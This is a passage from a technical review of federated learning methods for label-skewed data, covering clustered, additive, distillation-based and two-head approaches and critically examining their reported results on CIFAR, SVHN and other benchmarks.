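### What the theorem assumes

Diao and colleagues also offer a proof that joined features are better than those of an averaged extractor. It uses mutual information, written I(Z; Y), which measures how much the features Z reduce uncertainty about the label Y. Joined features contain everything in each extractor's own features, so

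I(joined; Y) ≥ I(extractor 1; Y)

and the same holds for extractor 2. This part is sound. The proof then states that, on client 1's data, the averaged extractor has less information about the label than extractor 1 does, and likewise for client 2. Combining the inequalities gives the result.

The statement about the averaged extractor is an assumption. Averaging weights produces a new function of the image, which could in principle have better features than either original. The paper's justification is that the averaged model is very different from each client's best model, but a different model is not necessarily less informative.

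The proof also doesn't cover distinguishing one client's classes from another's. Suppose client 1 has classes A and B, client 2 has C and D, and all four are equally common. Identifying an image's class then takes two bits of information. The first gives the pair, A and B or C and D, and the second gives the class within that pair. The inequalities concern each client's own data, so they cover only the second bit. Features that separate A from B and C from D could still fail to separate A from C, and the earlier sections suggest that such errors are a large part of the problem.

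Experiments support the conclusion better than the proof does. In a test with two clients on Fashion-MNIST, each with two classes, Diao and colleagues trained a linear classifier and measured its loss. When the clients swapped extractors, the loss on one client's data rose tenfold and on the other's about fortyfold. The authors then trained a classifier on both clients' data together:

| Extractor | Classification loss |
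|---|---|
| Client 1's | 0.081 |
| Client 2's | 0.246 |
| Averaged | 0.107 |
| Joined | 0.049 |

The joined extractor did best, although its classifier had twice as many features. The averaged extractor was worse than client 1's but much better than client 2's, so averaging had not destroyed all the useful features. It also improved with more rounds, and after three to five rounds of FedAvg its features looked about as good as FedConcat's after one.

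### Adding a shared model's output

A group can also keep its own model and add the output of a model that all groups share. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Structured Federated Learning through Clustered Additive Modeling*, use the logits

z(x) = h(x) + fₖ(x)

where h is the shared model and fₖ is the model of group k. In each round, a client trains a copy of its group's model while keeping the shared model fixed, and a copy of the shared model while keeping the group's model fixed. The server averages the first copies within each group and the second over all clients.

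Under pure label skew, this structure could separate the general task from the group's bias. The best logits for a group are log p(x | y) + log πₖ(y), up to a term that is the same for every class. If the shared model provides log p(x | y) plus the logarithm of the overall class shares, the group's model only has to supply

log πₖ(y) − log π(y)

which does not depend on the image. In the Gaussian example with balanced data overall, the shared model would score class B at 2x relative to A, and a group with a 95/5 prior would add −2.94. Leaving out the group's model at prediction time would then move the threshold back to 0 and raise balanced accuracy from 66% to 84%.

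The loss does not enforce this division, because it depends only on the sum of the shared and group logits. For example, raising the shared model's truck logit by one and lowering every group model's by one leaves all predictions unchanged. One version of the method starts with ordinary FedAvg rounds, which should push the shared model towards the general task. Ma and colleagues did not test the shared model alone, so it is unknown how much it had learned about classes missing from a group.

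Ma and colleagues mainly wanted to solve a different problem in IFCA, which they call "clustering collapse". One group model can get slightly ahead early on, attract more clients, improve further by training on their data, and end up with nearly all of them. In one of their CIFAR-10 tests with ten groups, a single group took in all the clients. Having a shared model learn what all clients have in common reduces how much a group model gains from getting ahead, and the groups stayed more even.

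These are the CIFAR-10 results with 200 clients, ten groups and α = 0.1, where "CAM" marks the versions with a shared model:

| Method | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 25.6% | 11.4% |
| Ten FedAvg models voting | 27.8% | 13.7% |
| IFCA | 47.6% | 23.4% |
| IFCA with CAM | 72.5% | 42.9% |
| FeSEM | 67.0% | 31.7% |
| FeSEM with CAM | 80.1% | 59.2% |

The gains are large, but both scores come from each client's own test set, and neither is balanced accuracy over all ten classes. With α = 0.1, always predicting a client's most common class would give about 67% accuracy on average, or more under Hsu and colleagues' version of the recipe. Macro-F1 gives the classes equal weight, so it is harder to inflate. But predicting a class missing from a client's test set is always a mistake, so models that never predict missing classes also get a higher macro-F1.

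FedAvg's 25.6% is also very low for CIFAR-10. Clients took only ten local steps per round for 100 rounds, with a small learning rate, so the shared model had probably not finished training. The voting models show that more networks alone add little, although the comparison does not include an IFCA model twice as large.

### Features from other groups

*FEDDAG* (Pramanik, Kantarcioglu and colleagues, 2026) falls between FedConcat and keeping groups separate. Each group's model has two feature extractors, and its classifier uses the joined features of both. The group trains the primary extractor on its own data, and other groups train the secondary one on theirs.

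To train one group's secondary extractor, the server sends it to a second group that has plenty of the classes the first group needs. Clients in the second group keep their own primary extractor and classifier fixed and use them alongside the secondary extractor while training it on their own images. The server then passes the changes back to the first group. The images never leave the clients that hold them.

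The server chooses these helper groups by scoring each pair of groups. Every client ranks its classes from rarest to most common. A client with 100 cats, 20 dogs and 5 trucks has a demand of 3 for trucks, 2 for dogs and 1 for cats, and its supply is the reverse. For each class, the server multiplies one group's demand by the other group's supply and by a measure of how similar the class looks in both groups, then adds the results. Each group gets help from the two groups with the highest scores.

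The score can identify groups that would help with rare classes, but not groups that would supply missing ones. The paper defines the similarity between two clients as zero for any class that only one of them has, so a class that is completely missing from one group adds nothing to the score of a group that could supply it.

#### Separating shared features from model size

A model with two extractors might do better simply because it is larger. Pramanik and colleagues checked this with a version in which each group trains both extractors on its own data. In this test, each client had a fifth of the classes and clients had very different amounts of data:

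| Dataset | One extractor | Two extractors, no sharing | Two extractors, with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.7% | 88.8% | 90.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.8% | 92.6% | 93.8% |
| SVHN | 91.9% | 92.0% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.4% | 70.3% | 72.8% |

Adding a second extractor without sharing changes almost nothing, while sharing adds 1.2 to 2.6 points. This is good evidence that other groups' data improve a group's features. Sharing also added 2.1 points in a CIFAR-10 test where groups had conflicting labels. A feature such as wheel shape can help both groups even if they give the object different names.

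Pramanik and colleagues report "balanced accuracy, averaged across clients", but the test must cover mainly the classes each client has. If it covered all ten CIFAR-10 classes equally, a model that recognises only its own two classes could score at most 20%, far below the reported 90.8%. The results therefore show that sharing helps groups with their own classes.

The secondary extractor is also likely to help less with missing classes, because each group trains its classifier only on its own clients' data. Even if the extractor has learned good truck features, a group without trucks has no examples to connect those features with the label "truck", and training keeps pushing the truck logit down. FedConcat avoids this problem by training its final classifier on all clients' data.

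The second extractor roughly doubles each client's computation, because clients train both their own group's primary extractor and a secondary extractor for others. They can reduce the extra work by training the secondary extractor only in some rounds.

### Pulling models towards a shared one

Penalties on the distance between weights allow groups to share knowledge without a larger final model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LCFed*, apply different penalties to different layers. Each client has its own model with weights ω, and φ stands for all the layers before the classifier. The client minimises

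loss on its own data + (μ/2) · ‖ω − Ωₖ‖² + (λ/2) · ‖φ − Φ‖²

where Ωₖ is the average model of the client's group and Φ combines the earlier layers of all clients. The classifier is pulled only towards the group's average, while the earlier layers are pulled towards both averages. If μ and λ are equal, the combined pull is towards the point halfway between them.

Early layers are thought to learn general visual patterns and depend less on a client's classes. Luo and colleagues found partial support for this when they compared client models layer by layer, as the models differed most in the classifier. But similarity fell steadily with depth, and LCFed pulls every layer except the last towards the overall average, including late layers that may need to differ between clients.

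On CIFAR-100 at α = 0.1, LCFed reached 51.3% accuracy, compared with 35.4% for FedAvg, 38.6% for IFCA and 43.5% for FedPer, in which clients share all layers except the classifier. With ten classes per client, its lead over IFCA shrank to less than 0.1 points. On MNIST at α = 0.1, LCFed scored 97.3%, below both FedAvg and IFCA. The CIFAR-10 results are harder to use because the row where LCFed should appear is labelled "FedAC", the name of an earlier method by the same authors.

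These scores measure each client's personal model. With eight CIFAR-100 classes per client, LCFed scored 64.5%, almost twice the score of FedAvg's shared model. A small network trained on only eight classes could not plausibly reach 64.5% on all 100, so the test sets probably match the clients' own classes. Zhang and colleagues found that using both penalties worked best, but on these tests that shows only better performance on familiar classes. They do not report balanced accuracy.

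#### Weighting the groups

Ahmad, Brandić and colleagues (2025), in *Clustered Federated Learning with Hierarchical Knowledge Distillation*, combine the group models into a global model and then pull each group model towards it. Their method, CFLHKD, averages the groups' weights with the factors

ρₖ ∝ |Dₖ| · aₖ · exp(−λ · ‖wₖ − w_g‖²)

where |Dₖ| is the amount of data in group k, aₖ is its model's accuracy, wₖ is its weights and w_g is the global model's weights. Large groups, accurate models and models close to the global one count for more. Each group then minimises its own loss plus λ · ‖wₖ − w_g‖².

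The method's name refers to distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce other models' predictions, but the printed equations contain no such step. They average weights and penalise distances between weights, so the method has the same problems as averaging very different networks.

When groups have different classes, the factors could also favour the wrong models. Suppose two groups have the same amount of data and equally accurate models, but their models' squared distances to the global model are 1 and 3. With λ = 1, the closer group gets 88% of the weight and the other gets 12%. If the second model is further away because its group has unusual classes, the global model learns little about those classes. The accuracy term may add to the problem if each group measures accuracy on its own data, because a group with few classes then has an easier test and gets more weight.

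On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.5, CFLHKD scored 82.3%, compared with 80.5% for IFCA and 76.8% for FedAvg. Without the pull towards the global model, CFLHKD scored 79.1%. The strength of the pull, λ, also affects the score. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, the pixel-labelling score was 72.1 with no pull, 74.5 with λ = 0.1 and 72.7 with λ = 0.5.

The largest lead was on HAM10000, a set of skin-lesion images, where CFLHKD scored 78.9% and FedAvg 67.3%. About two thirds of the images in HAM10000 show ordinary moles. On a test set with the same class proportions, a model that always predicted "mole" would do about as well as FedAvg. Ahmad and colleagues report ordinary accuracy but not balanced accuracy or per-class recall, so the gain could come from better recognition of moles or of rare lesions such as melanoma.

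#### The claimed drop on broader data

Ahmad and colleagues write that group models trained in isolation are up to 6.8% less accurate on broader and unseen data than models trained with cooperation between groups. This would suggest that sharing helps group models beyond their own data, but none of the paper's tables shows how group models perform on broader data. The only 6.8-point difference is on HAM10000, where CFLHKD scored 78.9% and another clustered method, ICFL, scored 72.1%. Those scores are from the main comparison of methods, which the paper does not describe as a test on broader data.

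The paper's theory of why group models grow apart is also weak. It takes the squared distance between two group models' weights to be proportional to the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between their data in both directions. The paper gives no derivation, and the formula fails when one group has a class that the other lacks, which is the case that matters most here. The divergence is then infinite, but the distance between two real networks is finite. In another formula, the share of wrongly grouped clients rises every round by an amount that depends on the models' distance from the best global model. Unless that distance shrinks quickly, the share would eventually exceed 100%.

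#### Switching to new digits

One experiment resembles the lung hospital that starts to receive patients with fractures. MNIST clients trained on the digits 0 to 4 and switched to the digits 5 to 9 at round 50. Ahmad and colleagues call this concept drift, although the correct labels stay the same and only the clients' classes change. They measured how far accuracy fell and how many rounds it took to recover:

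| Method | Drop in accuracy | Rounds to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Clients training alone | 14.2% | did not recover |
| FedAvg | 12.5% | 15 |
| IFCA | 8.2% | 6 |
| CFLHKD | 2.1% | 2 |

CFLHKD has the smallest drop, but the other drops are too small for the experiment as described. A client that trained alone on the digits 0 to 4 has never seen the new digits, so its accuracy on them should fall to nearly zero. A drop of 14.2% suggests that the clients had already trained on some of the new digits before the test, or that the test still included many old ones. The results may show that CFLHKD adapts quickly once new examples arrive, but they are not evidence that its group models recognised classes missing from their training data.

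## Distilling group models into one model

Averaging weights can erase features that one group's model needs. Distillation instead trains a "student" model to reproduce the predictions of one or more "teachers". These predictions replace labels, so the student needs only unlabelled inputs. The teachers can have different architectures, which weight averaging does not allow, as long as they give probabilities for the same classes.

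### FedDF

Lin, Kong and colleagues (2020), in *Ensemble Distillation for Robust Model Fusion in Federated Learning*, added a distillation step to FedAvg. In each round of their method, FedDF:

1. Clients train the shared model on their own data and return it.
2. The server averages the returned weights, which gives the student its starting point.
3. The server runs a batch of unlabelled images through every returned model and averages the logits.
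4. The server trains the student to match the combined prediction, then repeats steps 3 and 4 for up to 10,000 batches.
5. The student becomes the shared model for the next round.

For an image x and K returned models with logits zₖ(x), the student minimises

KL( softmax((1/K) · Σₖ zₖ(x)) ‖ softmax(z_student(x)) )

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart.

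The experiments used 20 clients, eight of them in each round, for 100 rounds with 40 passes over the local data. These are the shared models' accuracies on the full test sets:

| Dataset and split | FedAvg | FedAvg with group normalisation | FedDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, α = 1 | 76.0% | 78.6% | 80.7% |
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.1 | 62.2% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| CIFAR-100, α = 1 | 35.6% | 42.5% | 47.4% |
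| CIFAR-100, α = 0.1 | 29.1% | 36.7% | 39.3% |

The first column uses batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs with statistics from a batch of images and works poorly when clients' images differ. Group normalisation rescales each image separately. Switching to group normalisation removes much of FedDF's lead over the first column, but FedDF is still two to five points ahead. FedDF also learned much faster. At α = 0.1, it reached 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 39 rounds, while FedAvg took 325.

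The unlabelled images do not have to show the classes the student is learning. CIFAR-100 images worked for distilling CIFAR-10 models, and images from a pretrained generator worked about as well as real ones, though random noise worked less well. The student's accuracy was close to the combined teachers' on CIFAR-10 but about six points below theirs on ImageNet, which has far more classes than the images used for distillation.

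FedDF still used some labels. The server held back 10% of the CIFAR training images, with their labels, to decide when to stop distilling. In tests with a network that had no normalisation layers, the server also used these images to identify and discard client models that predicted at random. Discarding them raised FedAvg's accuracy from 7.5% to 78.3% at α = 1, but would be risky under stronger skew. A model that always predicts its client's only class also scores no better than random guessing, so the server might discard the only model trained on that class.

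### When the average picks the wrong class

FedDF's clients start every round from a shared model that already knows something about all the classes. Group models that train separately have no such common knowledge, and averaging their predictions can go wrong. Suppose five groups have two CIFAR-10 classes each, and their models label a picture of a cat:

| Group's classes | Prediction for the cat picture |
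|---|---|
| Cat, deer | cat 0.8, deer 0.2 |
| Dog, frog | dog 0.9, frog 0.1 |
| Horse, ship | horse 0.9, ship 0.1 |
| Bird, aeroplane | bird 0.9, aeroplane 0.1 |
| Car, truck | car 0.9, truck 0.1 |

The average gives "cat" a probability of 0.8/5 = 0.16, and "dog", "horse", "bird" and "car" 0.9/5 = 0.18 each. One group model is right, but the student learns to give each of the four wrong answers a higher probability than the correct one.

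"Cat" wins only if the first group's model is more confident than every other group's. Training doesn't ensure this, because a model trained only on dogs and frogs is never penalised for putting all its probability on those two classes. "Cat" can be even less likely to win when other groups share a class. If two of the groups without cats had trained on dogs and both gave "dog" a probability of 0.9, the average for "dog" would be 0.36. The first group could raise the average for "cat" only to 0.20, even if it gave "cat" a probability of 1.

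Averaging logits, as FedDF does, does not solve the problem. If every group model assigns the same tiny probability to each class missing from its data, the combined prediction is 11.8% for "cat" and 12.1% for each of the four wrong classes. "Cat" would win if the other group models assigned it a higher probability than the first assigns to "dog", "horse", "bird" and "car". Local training lowers the probability of missing classes in every group model, but the size of the drop has little to do with which model is right.

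Weighting groups by how certain they seem can also favour the less informed groups. *FedCDC* (2025) describes FedHKT, which groups clients, trains one model per group with FedAvg and then distils the group models into one. FedHKT weights the group models by entropy, −Σ p · log p over the classes, which is zero for a completely certain prediction. In the cat example, the informed group's entropy is 0.50 and each of the others' is 0.33. If lower entropy meant a higher weight, the informed group would get the least weight.

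#### Measuring the failure

In *Who to Trust?*, Kovalchuk, Son and colleagues (2025) tested plain averaging of probabilities with 20 clients. Each client had 5,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images from a fixed number of classes, and all clients shared 5,000 unlabelled images. In each of 50 rounds, the clients trained on their own images, then learned from the combined predictions on the shared images.

They compared the plain average with weights that depend on the image. Each client describes the logits its model usually produces by fitting one Gaussian distribution to each of its classes. If a shared image produces logits that are unlikely under all of these distributions, the client probably does not know the image's class. The server sets client i's weight to

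wᵢ(x) = exp(τ · ℓᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(τ · ℓⱼ(x))

where ℓᵢ(x) is the log-likelihood of the image's logits under client i's distributions. With τ = 0 this is the plain average, and larger values concentrate the weight on fewer clients. These are the clients' average accuracies on all ten classes, each taken from the best round:

| Classes per client | Plain average | Weighted, τ = 1 | Weighted, τ = 0.25 |
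|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.7% | 39.5% | 38.3% |
| 3 | 41.9% | 59.4% | 61.0% |
| 5 | 65.3% | 69.0% | 71.4% |
| 7 | 72.6% | 71.2% | 73.9% |
| 9 | 75.4% | 73.2% | 75.0% |

With two classes per client, the plain average scores barely above the 20% that a client could reach by recognising only its own classes. Weighting the average nearly doubles that score. With nine classes per client, the plain average scores slightly higher than the weighted one.

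Kovalchuk and colleagues explain this reversal with a bound on the mean squared error of the combined prediction:

error ≤ B² + σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ) · χ)

Here B measures the systematic error that remains after weighting, σ² is the variance of the clients' random errors, ρ is how strongly those errors correlate, and χ is the average of Σ wᵢ(x)² over the images. Equal weights minimise χ, so they are best at cancelling random errors, but they don't reduce B. For example, if a model trained only on dogs and frogs systematically mistakes cats for dogs, adding more clients like it does not cancel the error. Unequal weights can lower B, although they raise χ, and this trade-off is worthwhile when many classes are missing.

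The weighted scores with two classes per client are still far below 80.8%, the accuracy of a reference model trained on 10,000 labelled images from all the classes. One likely reason is that a model can produce ordinary-looking "dog" logits for a cat, and the weighting then does not reveal the mistake. With four or fewer classes per client, Scaffold, which shares model weights, matched or slightly outperformed the weighted methods. Distillation had a clearer advantage in communication. On CIFAR-100, each client transferred about 50 MB over 25 rounds, compared with 468 MB for five rounds of Scaffold.

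Each client also reveals its classes to the server, because it uploads one Gaussian for each. *CRAD* (2026) removes the server and the public data. Clients learn directly from each other, drop teachers that disagree with the consensus, and weight the rest by how precisely they can estimate each teacher's accuracy on a class. *CRAD* had the best global accuracy in its tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of medical images. Relying on consensus could be a weakness when only one client has examples of a class.

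### DisUE: choosing the label before the image

With an unlabelled image, the server does not know which group to trust. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling A Universal Expert from Clustered Federated Learning*, reverse the order. Their server first chooses a label, gives more weight to groups with many examples of that class, and then generates an image to go with the label. Their method, DisUE, repeats these steps in each round:

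1. The participating clients train copies of one "universal" model on their own data.
2. The server groups the clients by the cosine similarity of their weights. The clustering algorithm, affinity propagation, chooses the number of groups itself.
3. The server averages the weights within each group, which gives the group models.
4. It averages the group models to get a starting point for the student.
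5. It distils the group models into the student with synthetic images, and the student becomes the next universal model.

The group models therefore last for only one round. Every client starts the next round from the universal model, whichever group it was in.

#### Labels and weights

Let nₖ(y) be the number of examples of class y in group k. The server draws each label with a probability proportional to the class's total count over the groups,

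p(y) ∝ Σₖ nₖ(y)

and gives group k the weight

aₖ(y) = nₖ(y) / Σⱼ nⱼ(y)

If one group has 900 trucks and another has 100, they get weights of 0.9 and 0.1 for images generated as trucks. In the cat example, only the first group has cats, so it gets all the weight. The student's target for "cat" is then 0.8 instead of 0.16.

The method samples labels in proportion to each class's overall share of the data, so a class that is rare everywhere also gets few synthetic images. The classes in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are equally common overall, so tests on these datasets don't reveal this limitation.

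#### The generator and its losses

The generator is a neural network on the server that turns random noise z and a label y into a synthetic image x̂. It never sees a real image and learns only from how the group models respond. Three losses guide the training:

- **Transfer:** Σₖ aₖ(y) · KL(pₖ(x̂) ‖ p_student(x̂)), where pₖ and p_student are the two models' class probabilities. The student lowers this loss by matching the groups' weighted average prediction. The generator tries to raise it by producing images on which the student and the groups disagree.
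- **Fidelity:** −Σₖ aₖ(y) · log pₖ(y | x̂). This is low when the groups that have class y recognise the image as y.
- **Diversity:** exp(−(1/Q²) · Σ ‖x̂ᵢ − x̂ⱼ‖ · ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖), with the sum running over all pairs in a batch of Q images. It is low when different noise produces different images.

In the paper's combined formula, the generator maximises all three losses, which would reward unrecognisable and identical images. In the separate formula for the fidelity loss, the generator minimises that loss, so the signs in the combined formula are probably a mistake.

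The weights do not make up for information that every group lacks. The cat-and-deer group's model can help the generator separate cats from deer, but not cats from dogs. It could classify a synthetic image as a cat even if the image looks much like a dog. The shared starting model helps because each group model keeps some of what the universal model learned about other classes.

#### Results

The experiments had 100 clients, 15% of them active in each round, and ran for 500 rounds. FedFTG is an earlier method that also distils with a generator. PACFL is another clustered method. These are the average test accuracies, in per cent, over five runs:

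| Method | SVHN, α = 0.1 | SVHN, α = 0.01 | CIFAR-10, α = 0.1 | CIFAR-10, α = 0.01 | CIFAR-100, α = 0.1 | CIFAR-100, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 90.9 | 73.8 | 74.5 | 51.9 | 42.1 | 30.9 |
| Scaffold | 91.2 | 69.5 | 75.4 | 48.9 | 25.3 | 17.8 |
| FedDF | 89.8 | 60.9 | 71.8 | 45.8 | 39.8 | 7.1 |
| FedFTG | 90.9 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 51.6 | 36.6 | 30.9 |
| IFCA | 88.6 | 81.7 | 66.3 | 53.9 | 42.3 | 30.9 |
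| CFL | 69.0 | 68.2 | 55.4 | 47.6 | 38.3 | 26.3 |
| PACFL | 87.5 | 80.7 | 67.3 | 55.9 | 43.1 | 31.0 |
| DisUE | 93.3 | 83.0 | 76.2 | 58.8 | 44.4 | 31.9 |

DisUE has the highest score in every column. It leads FedAvg by nine points on SVHN and seven on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.01, but by only one point on CIFAR-100. The paper gives no standard deviations, so the one-point lead could be due to chance.

On CIFAR-100 at α = 0.01, FedDF reaches only 7.1% accuracy, against 30.9% for FedAvg. The averaging problem probably contributes, since at this α most teachers can recognise only a few of the 100 classes. Poor synthetic images may also have caused part of the gap, because this version of FedDF used a generator instead of the real photographs in the original experiments. However, FedFTG used the same generator architecture and performed about as well as FedAvg.

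On CIFAR-10, IFCA scores lower than FedAvg at α = 0.1 (66.3% against 74.5%) but higher at α = 0.01 (53.9% against 51.9%). Leng and colleagues attribute this to fairly balanced classes at α = 0.1. That is doubtful, because a client's largest class typically makes up two thirds of its data at that setting. FedAvg may simply do worse at α = 0.01, where each round averages 15 models that were each trained almost entirely on one class.

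#### What the scores measure

The IFCA result is hard to interpret because the paper does not describe its test data or how it scores methods that produce several models.

Some scores suggest a shared, balanced test set. At α = 0.01, IFCA scored 53.9%, whereas always predicting a client's most common class would score about 94% on data like that client's own. Other scores fit this less well. On CIFAR-100, PACFL reached 34.4% with IID data but 43.1% at α = 0.1, and skewed training data would not normally help a model on a balanced test. DisUE's scores are easier to interpret because it produces one universal model, but they are balanced accuracies only if the test set was balanced.

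#### How much each part adds

Leng and colleagues also added their distillation step to four existing clustered methods at α = 0.01:

| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFCA | 81.7% → 82.9% | 53.9% → 55.3% | 30.9% → 32.0% |
| CFL | 68.2% → 69.8% | 47.6% → 49.1% | 26.3% → 28.7% |
| CFL-GP | 69.0% → 71.4% | 48.6% → 50.6% | 26.8% → 28.8% |
| PACFL | 80.7% → 84.1% | 55.9% → 58.9% | 31.0% → 34.3% |

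All twelve scores rose by 1.2 to 3.4 points. PACFL with the added step scored higher than DisUE on all three datasets, so DisUE's way of grouping clients was not the best choice for these tests.

On SVHN at α = 0.01, removing the whole distillation step from DisUE cut accuracy from 83.0% to 72.8%. Weighting all groups equally cut it only to 82.1%, and removing the label sampling only to 82.2%. The class-specific weights, which solve the cat example in theory, therefore added less than one percentage point, probably because the group models start from the universal model and retain more information about their missing classes than the groups in the example. Averaging clients into groups before distillation may also give the server better teachers than single clients would be.

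DisUE encrypts the calculation of similarities between clients, but the server still needs the number of examples of each class in every group, because the label sampling and the weights both depend on these counts. If a group has few clients, its counts reveal a lot about each client's counts.

### Letting a model answer "unknown"

The groups in the cat example go wrong because they must choose among the classes they know. *Towards Addressing Label Skews in One-Shot Federated Learning* (Diao, Li and He, 2023) introduced FedOV, which also lets client models answer "unknown". FedOV uses a single round of communication, after which the clients' models vote on each input. During local training, each client learns the "unknown" class from artificial outliers, which it makes by corrupting its own images and then using adversarial training to make them harder to tell from real ones. FedOV needs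 no public data, and it significantly improved accuracy over earlier one-round methods under several kinds of label skew. *FedOS* (2022) had already added "unknown" examples to local training over many rounds, with good results when clients were very different and a slight gain when they were more similar.

In FedCC, Ye and colleagues use unlabelled public images for the "unknown" class instead of generating outliers. Each round has five steps:

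1. Each client trains its model to match the server's combined predictions on the public images. The first round skips this step.
2. The client trains on its own labelled data.
3. It gives every public image a pseudo-label, a provisional label based on its own model's prediction, and trains on the public images and its own data together.
4. It sends the server its predictions for the public images, including the probability of "unknown".
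5. The server weights each client by 1 minus its probability of "unknown" for that image, averages the predictions, removes "unknown" and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one.

In the cat example, suppose the informed group now assigns 0.8 to "cat", 0.1 to "deer" and 0.1 to "unknown", while each other group assigns 0.2 to one of its own classes and 0.8 to "unknown". Before rescaling, the informed group's weight is 0.9 and each other group's weight is 0.2. The combined prediction is 74% for "cat" and 4% for each of the four wrong classes from the other groups.

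#### The pseudo-label rule

A pseudo-label divides its probability between "unknown" and m(x), the most likely of the client's common classes:

- class m(x) gets a(x)
- "unknown" gets 1 − a(x)

with

a(x) = (b − h(x)) / (b + u)

The three quantities on the right measure uncertainty:

- b is the entropy of the client's prediction for a single-colour image. Like the predictions for random noise in FedConcat-ID, this prediction reflects the model's bias towards its common classes. The client first mixes in 0.1% of a uniform prediction, which keeps b above zero.
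- u is log(C − M + 1), where C is the number of classes and M is the number of common ones, meaning those that get more than 2% in the prediction for the single-colour image.
- h(x) is the entropy of the prediction for image x, or b if that is smaller.

Suppose a client has two equally common classes out of ten. Then b is about 0.70 and u is log 9 ≈ 2.20. If the model gives one class all the probability for an image, h(x) is zero and a(x) is 0.24, so the pseudo-label is still 76% "unknown". If the prediction's entropy is 0.70 or more, the pseudo-label is entirely "unknown". For a client with one class, b is only about 0.009, and a(x) never exceeds 0.004.

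A one-class client therefore labels almost every public image "unknown", including images of its own class. The method can still work because the client's labelled images count for more. The loss on the public images has a weight of 0.2, so with plenty of data and a flexible enough model, the client's probability for its class c approaches

p(x | c) / (p(x | c) + 0.2 · p_public(x))

where p_public(x) is how common an input like x is among the public images. If a tenth of the public images show class c and the classes do not overlap, this is 1/1.02 ≈ 98% for images of class c and close to zero for all others.

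The formula also explains how the server can compare two classes when no client has both. Every client learns to distinguish its own classes from the same set of public images, which puts the clients' outputs on a common scale. The public images serve the same purpose as the shared third class in the section on the limits of transfer.

#### Results under extreme skew

In Ye and colleagues' main test of FedCC, the model must answer with one of the real classes, unlike in their test of client models. With one CIFAR-10 class per client, FedCC reached 67.3%, while FedDF scored 11.7%, FedHKT scored 11.1%, and none of the 15 baselines exceeded 12.7%. FedCC did only slightly better with two classes per client, reaching 68.2%.

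FedCC's advantage depends on the skew. At α = 0.05, it scored 60.9% on CIFAR-10, at least three points ahead of every baseline. At α = 0.5, it scored 74.7%, while several baselines exceeded 76%. On CIFAR-100 at α = 0.5, it scored 48.9%, slightly below the best baseline.

The baselines' near-random accuracy is partly due to the training schedule. Clients made 20 passes over their data in each of only 15 rounds, so models trained on a single class had a long time to forget the others within each round. In the DisUE experiments, which used five passes per round and 500 rounds, FedAvg reached 51.9% on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.01, where nearly all of each client's data is also from one class. FedCC's lead over a well-tuned FedAvg would probably be much smaller than 55 points.

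Methods that average weights, such as FedAvg, also did not use the public images. FedDF and FedHKT did, so comparison with them is better evidence that the "unknown" class itself helps.

#### Public data and the cost of many models

FedCC's public images were a random tenth of the training set with the labels removed, so they came from the same source as the clients' images and covered all the classes. This is about as favourable as public data can be. If the public images included no cats or similar animals, a client with only dogs would have little reason to answer "unknown" for a cat. The server can also still see which classes a client has, because a client that answers "unknown" to everything except dogs reveals that it has dogs. Hospitals may struggle to find suitable public images, a limitation that Kovalchuk and colleagues acknowledge in their own method.

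At test time, FedCC uses all the clients' final models instead of a single distilled model. The clients send these models to the server, which runs each new image through all of them and combines the answers with the same weights as in training. Ten clients therefore need about ten times the computation of one model. Sending whole models also gives up some of the privacy and communication savings from sharing only predictions. The server could instead train one student on the final combined predictions for the public images, as FedDF does, but Ye and colleagues do not report how accurate such a student would be.

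## Keeping a general model beside the local one

Distillation and voting are meant to produce one predictor that handles every class equally well. In the Gaussian example, the 95/5 client can reach 96% accuracy on its own data or 84% on balanced data, but not both with the same threshold. But it can keep two models, or two classifiers, and use the one that suits the data it has to classify.

FedAvg already produces both a general model, which the server makes by averaging, and a local one, which is the client's own copy after local training. Chen and Chao (2021), in *On Bridging Generic and Personalized Federated Learning for Image Classification*, point out that researchers usually discard the local copies. They found that, on clients' own distributions, these copies matched or beat most methods designed for personalisation.

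### Two heads on shared features

Chen and Chao's method, FedRoD, gives each client one feature extractor and two classifiers, or heads. The general head G computes logits from the features h, and the personal head Pᵢ adds a correction for client i:

general logits = G(h)

personal logits = G(h) + Pᵢ(h)

In each round:

1. The server sends the extractor and the general head to the clients.
2. Each client trains both with Balanced Softmax, the corrected loss from the section on classifier bias.
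3. At the same time, the client trains its personal head with ordinary cross-entropy on the personal logits. This second loss does not change the extractor or the general head.
4. The server averages the extractors and general heads. In the basic version, each personal head stays with its client.

Ideally, the general head learns log p(x | y) and the personal head only has to add log πᵢ(y). FedRoD enforces this division by giving the general head its own loss. Ma and colleagues' additive models allow a similar division but do not enforce it.

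Chen and Chao tested FedRoD on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 20 clients, with 40% of them taking part in each of 100 rounds, and averaged the results of five runs. General accuracy is the averaged model's score on the balanced test set. Personal accuracy is the score of each client's model on the same images, weighted by each class's share of that client's data, which is the formula for own-distribution accuracy. The two scores therefore differ only in the model and the class weights.

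| Method | CIFAR-10, α = 0.1: general / personal | CIFAR-10, α = 0.3: general / personal | CIFAR-100, α = 0.1: general / personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained alone | – / 87.4% | – / 75.7% | – / 40.0% |
| FedAvg | 57.6% / 90.5% | 68.6% / 85.1% | 41.8% / 70.2% |
| Ditto | 58.1% / 86.8% | 69.7% / 81.5% | 41.7% / 68.5% |
| FedDyn | 63.4% / 92.4% | 72.5% / 85.4% | 43.0% / 72.0% |
| FedRoD | 68.5% / 92.5% | 76.9% / 86.8% | 45.9% / 72.3% |

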